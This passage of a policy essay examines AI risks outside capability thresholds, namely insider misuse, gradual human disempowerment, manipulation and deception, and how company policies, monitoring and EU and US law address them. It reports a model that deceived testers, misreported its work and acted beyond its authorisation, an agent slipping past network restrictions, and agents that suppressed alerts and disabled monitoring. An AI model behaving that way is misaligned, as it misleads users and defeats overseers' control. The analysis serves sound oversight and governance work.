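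This is a recommendation for the industry, not a commitment. Anthropic itself plans, at that stage, to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or models. Under its current rules, the chief executive is one of two people who decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it only if a comparison with competitors' models plays a major part in the case for going ahead. But at least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

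The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Google DeepMind is describing its current misuse levels and Anthropic is describing a future model. They differ in what they count as an insider threat. Anthropic's recommendation extends to a chief executive, who has legitimate access and can usually change the rules that restrict everyone else. But such a control works only if somebody else has the power to keep it switched on.

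Anthropic's timing is harder to defend, because a leader could misuse a model well below the threshold for automated research, for example by giving a popular assistant a political slant. The recommendation would not yet apply, and Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse are not designed for that case.

OpenAI said in November 2026 that it monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. This monitoring covers much of what an insider might do with an agent, but the company describes the monitors as detecting mistakes or unsafe behaviour by the model. A model that faithfully carried out a senior person's improper order might not look mistaken or unsafe, unless somebody had given the monitors criteria for identifying improper orders.

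### Institutions that come to follow the output

People could also lose power even if nobody plots to take it and no model disobeys. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by observing that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they also influence them simply by being needed. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies have to employ people and sell them things they want.

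Companies and states depend less on people if AI does the work more cheaply. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that hands decisions to AI. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes AI harder to do without. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens whose wages it no longer needs to tax. Changes in one area also make changes in the others harder to resist, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.

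In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay well off but lose influence. If output grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 12%, workers' total income doubles, but they direct a much smaller part of the economy. Since nobody would need to feel poorer, this change could go far before it caused alarm. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford basic necessities. The researchers think this could end in human extinction.

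Every model in this story could be doing what its owner asked, so the researchers conclude that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that because no single agent or event causes the loss of control, much of the work of managing it has to happen after release, by attending to how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

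The strongest objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that the scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but omits feedback that would slow the process. Workers might organise, politicians might campaign against AI, and countries might take different paths. People also act on what they expect, so the prospect of losing control to AI could set off a large conflict well before AI systems were capable of taking control, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Given the historical record, Jedlička thinks people are unlikely to slide into powerlessness without serious opposition.

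Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this. They doubt that people would manage to coordinate, because the pressure in each area undermines resistance in the others. That explains why resistance would be difficult, but not that it would fail. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a struggle but no assurance that people would win it, and uses the historical comparisons mainly to illustrate recurring patterns. Neither side can settle the matter with data, since no society has yet stopped depending on human work. The timing of opposition would matter a great deal, because a strike is powerful when an employer cannot replace the strikers, and people would lose that leverage as AI adoption went on.

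### Whether a capability threshold could cover these cases

A threshold could cover part of the first case, because a developer could test an agent's ability to recruit and direct people. The developer might give the agent a small budget and ask it to complete a harmless project using volunteers who each see one piece, then record how often it finishes before anyone works out what the whole project is. Existing levels fit this ability poorly. Google DeepMind's manipulation level concerns models that systematically change beliefs and behaviour, but a courier who carries a box for $25 is only doing a job and has not changed any belief. OpenAI studies social engineering but sets no threshold for it.

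Even a good capability test would miss the danger that comes from what an agent can access. The same agent is nearly harmless without a payment card or a way to contact strangers, and giving it both would not change its score. AISI made a mistake of this kind. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

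For leaders and insiders, authority matters most. A president could put the same obedient AI systems in charge of the police that a mayor uses to schedule buses. A developer can learn from a capability test whether a system is good enough to replace officials, but not whose orders it will follow or what those orders will be.

Gradual disempowerment depends on adoption, which no test of a model can measure. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings comes closest to covering it, because it is based partly on how heavily people rely on a model. But that threshold concerns sabotage, which may not occur in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe. A threshold based on reliance alone would also be hard to apply, because each developer sees only its own customers. If ten companies each supplied the model behind a different 8% of a ministry's decisions, AI would be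 behind 80% of them, but every company could truthfully report that the ministry hardly relied on its product.

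## Safeguards that do not depend on capability thresholds

A model that reaches no capability threshold may still be subject to other safeguards. A usage rule can forbid a person's intended use, a scheduled risk assessment can identify the danger, a behavioural test can stop the model's release, and monitoring can reveal harm after release. Each safeguard is triggered by a different event and covers only some of the routes to harm that need no code.

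| Safeguard | What sets it off | Who decides | Non-code routes it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage rules and misuse investigations | A forbidden request or suspicious account | The developer's staff and automated filters | Weapons advice, persuasion campaigns by outsiders, fraud through hired people |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | A date, every three to six months | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Weapons advice and deception; others if the authors include them |
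| OpenAI's alignment tests and safety cases | A planned training run, internal deployment or release | Safety staff and company leaders | Deception, and agents that exceed their authority |
| Monitoring after release | Behaviour or use that looks dangerous | The developer's staff, with help from AI | Mainly weapons advice and misbehaviour by the model |

### Usage rules and misuse investigations

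Usage rules cover the widest range of human misuse, because a developer can forbid a use without knowing how well its model could help with it. Anthropic addresses concerns outside its catastrophic-risk policy through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI handles persuasion similarly.

Such a rule is hard to enforce when a campaign is spread over many accounts. Suppose the group in the earlier vaccine scenario divides its 25 million conversations among 50,000 accounts. Each account then holds 500 conversations in a year, fewer than two a day, which looks like ordinary use. To find the campaign, an investigator has to notice what the accounts have in common.

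After release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search across accounts, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). They look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons, misbehaviour by the model itself, and distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its output. Manipulation is not on that list, although OpenAI said in 2025 that it separately investigates covert influence operations.

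Usage rules apply to users, so they do not address a model that deceives its user without being asked to. They also give little protection against the people who write them. If someone runs an open model on their own computer, the developer cannot enforce the rules by closing an account.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

A Risk Report is due regardless of the latest test results. For each threat the report covers, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, then explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It promises to acknowledge significant risks even where its own contribution looks small compared with other developers'. Each report must also cover the company's past record, including missed safety goals and notable changes to its safeguards.

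The report only has to cover the threats in Anthropic's table of thresholds, which don't include manipulation. But it must also state the criteria for choosing threats, which critics can challenge. If those criteria would plainly admit manipulation and the report leaves it out, an outsider can point to the inconsistency. This requirement is weaker than a threshold because nobody has to run a test, but it is more than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offers on manipulation.

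The rules leave a larger gap for models that Anthropic uses only internally. A report must include such a model only if the company finds that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models already covered. The same two dangers can trigger a separate analysis within 30 days. An unreleased model whose only unusual ability was persuasion would fall outside both rules, even though a company's leaders could use it without anyone outside knowing it existed.

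Outsiders can check part of this work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an external review at any time, and the reviewers must have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. A third party also reviews Anthropic's compliance roughly once a year, but it checks only whether the company followed its main procedures, so a report could pass that review and still be wrong about the danger.

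### How OpenAI came to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can withhold a model because of how it behaves in tests, even when no capability result requires it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in how it told users about its work. In internal tests it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

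Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model completed complex tasks more reliably and stopped short less often. But it also carried on without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. The two changes may be related, because a model that learns to push past obstacles can come to treat a missing permission as another obstacle. Jain said the balance was difficult to find.

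A capability threshold would have led to a different response. Earlier that month, OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity and then released it with stronger safeguards. It shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of a finding about the model's behaviour, and its stated grounds did not include a newly crossed capability level.

This is good evidence that a developer can act on deception without a threshold for it, but weaker evidence that developers will do so reliably. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no rule for how much deception should block a release, so the company's leaders used their discretion. News reports of the decision give neither the test scores nor the standard the model had to meet, so outsiders cannot judge how far it fell short. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after a summer of incidents, and the same scores might not have stopped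 a release otherwise.

Comparing a model with its predecessor can miss harm that grows with use. Suppose both models misreport their work in 1 task in 1,000, but people give the newer one ten times as many tasks. The tests would show no deterioration, but users would receive ten times as many false reports.

The decision also stopped only one version of the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will build later GPT-6 models on the same base, after looking for the cause of the problems and training the model with rewards for correct behaviour. This training may fix the fault, or it may teach the model to behave well only when it recognises a test.

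Tests for deception and overreach do not cover a model that faithfully serves a dangerous user. Such a model can pass these tests while running a manipulation campaign or helping an official seize power, as long as it stays within its instructions and reports honestly on its work.

### OpenAI's current release gates

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI made behavioural tests part of the safety reviews that a model must pass before internal use and again before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions from these reviews, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

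Before employees can use a model outside its isolated research environment, OpenAI tests its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, and how easy it is to monitor. As 日本時事新聞 explains, a model that cheats is easier to supervise if it writes down its intention to do so in its reasoning. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions. Others replay records of work by Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave.

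Replaying records of real work should make a test harder for the model to recognise, but these records come from programming. A model could handle other people's code honestly and still slant a policy summary, where no program fails and reviewers have no correct answer to check against. A test of honesty can therefore have the same problem as coding-centred thresholds. OpenAI runs other alignment and safety tests before public release, and outside organisations also test its most capable models, so the replayed records are only part of the evidence.

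A safety case could go further, because even if nobody has found that a model crosses a threshold, the developer must still argue that it is safe. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case also protects only against the dangers the developer thinks to include.

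OpenAI has invited outsiders to examine some of this evidence. The commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Over four months, a six-person team from Apollo will test four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting control.
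- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are central to strategic deception but have little bearing on persuasion or on help for malicious users. The access is also narrower than OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four groups seem able to speak to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors may ask to speak to more people and it expects to deepen the arrangement.

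The company also needs someone responsible for dangers outside its tracked categories. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Those three areas already have thresholds. In its statement, OpenAI named nobody responsible for manipulation, though Jain's wider role could include it.

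### What monitoring can catch

Monitoring works best when harm leaves a clear trace. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. Automated monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. It has since built a control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but the control does not shorten the time people take to decide whether to give that order.

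A forbidden network connection is easier to identify than a slanted summary, because every sentence in the summary may be true. A persuasive conversation can look like a helpful one, and it affects what the listener does later, often where the developer cannot see it. Monitoring after release is therefore a poor substitute for studying how a model influences people.

The monitored system can also interfere with the monitoring. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's use of several layers of protection is a sensible response, but layers help less if one capable model can defeat several of them in the same way.

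### What European law requires

Legal duties to assess severe risks usually depend on the size of a model's training run, so developers cannot avoid them because a model scores low on a capability test. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined.

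Signatories must assess four risks for every such model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, including through deception by the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers, including a single minister. Signatories must set measurable risk tiers for each of the Code's four specified systemic risks, including manipulation, and must also look for other systemic risks. OpenAI's governance framework lists manipulation without graded levels, which seems to fall short of the requirement for tiers.

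The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027. The Commission's enforcement has not yet established how much testing for manipulation is enough.

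### What the two American laws leave out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

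New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different test, called critical harm. The test required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Harm on that scale counted only if it came from one of the same four kinds of weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing amendments to align it with California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

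| Non-code route | EU Code | California, SB 53 | New York, June 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons advice | Named | Covered if the help is expert-level | Covered |
| Manipulation campaign run by people | Named | Omitted | Omitted |
| Strategic deception | Named within loss of control | Covered if the model evades control | Covered only if the conduct would be a crime |
| Unsupervised agent that directs people | Covered if it amounts to manipulation or loss of control | Covered for the listed crimes or if it evades control | Covered for a wider range of crimes |
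| Gradual loss of human influence | Not named | Omitted | Omitted |

If an unsupervised agent paid people to set fires that caused $2 billion of damage but hurt nobody, New York's original text would cover the case. California's probably would not unless the agent had also evaded control, since arson is not among its listed crimes. If an agent's unsupervised acts amounted to murder and killed 70 people, with nobody else seriously hurt, the case would meet California's casualty threshold but not New York's.

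The vaccine campaign would probably fall outside both definitions even if it killed 2,000 people, because humans would direct it and the deaths would come from many separate infections over months. California also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. That exclusion could matter for weapons advice, which often draws on published methods.

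California law covers some deception by models before it causes a disaster. Developers must report a model that uses deception to get round their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They can also be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own frameworks. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and developers can easily comply with vague commitments.

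Older, broader laws don't depend on a list of AI dangers. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleged that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them. OpenAI responds that every major developer has identified the same problem and that the suit singles the company out. The state could in principle bring a similar claim over a manipulation scandal, but only after the event, and it would have to prove what the company did.

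### How much the frameworks commit companies to

These laws rely heavily on developers' own frameworks, so the quality of those frameworks matters even for dangers that the laws name. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the process. The researchers published a score, the supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion.

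Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is in practices that at least one competitor had already promised to adopt.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues criticise the frameworks for concentrating on predefined categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, without a process for detecting new ones. They also found that companies had weakened some commitments without clearly justifying the change. When a company gives no reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a lowered standard. OpenAI left this doubt when it removed persuasion without saying which of its five criteria persuasion failed.

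The scores measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do. A company could run excellent manipulation studies without promising to, or promise them and do them badly. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. Several companies, including Anthropic, have since revised their frameworks. The ranking is a poor guide to which company is safest today, but the finding about unknown risks is directly relevant to dangers that need no code, because someone has to identify a danger before anyone can set a threshold for it.

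### Whether to add more thresholds

More thresholds would leave less to discretion. If OpenAI had a written threshold for deception, its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra would have followed a rule that outsiders could hold it to next time. A threshold for manipulation would add a test before release, alongside the investigations that begin only after misuse.

Companies have reasonable grounds for limiting what their thresholds cover. OpenAI reserves its tracked categories for areas where it has mature evaluations, and Anthropic wants its policy to stay "focused on our most central measures". A threshold that nobody can test may give false comfort, because a model will always appear to be below it. Existing thresholds already have this weakness. Every company in the December 2025 assessment scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without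 a measurable condition.

More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time and the errors are independent, at least one of three tests will flag it about 14% of the time, and at least one of ten about 40%. If every alarm led to a delay, staff would soon feel pressure to explain alarms away, including the real ones. Testing for a long list of minor dangers would also take up the time of the few specialists who can run a good weapons study.

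This is a strong argument against attaching heavy consequences to vague thresholds, but it doesn't rule out a precise threshold with a light consequence. Anthropic itself suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding measures attached. A developer could do the same for manipulation. It might measure how many people a model persuades to take a small, real action, and compare the result with what professional canvassers achieve. If the model did clearly better, the developer would run a larger study and limit bulk accounts. Only the larger study could delay a release, so if the first test proved misleading, the consequences would be modest.

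A threshold for deception would need to be based on behaviour, such as how often a model misreports its work, with evidence that the model does not behave well only because it recognises the tests. The risk that leaders will misuse an obedient model calls instead for limits on who can give it orders, and the risk that institutions will slowly come to depend on AI calls for records of where organisations use it.

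OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on superintelligent systems, published on 30 November 2026, would avoid the need to list every danger. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. The first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Such a broad limit could bring deception under scrutiny before anyone had written a threshold for it. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and it relies partly on perplexity, which is hard to compare between laboratories, as InfoCom reports. It would also do little about a persuasive model that behaved exactly as its user wished, because a developer could monitor that model reliably and find no fault.
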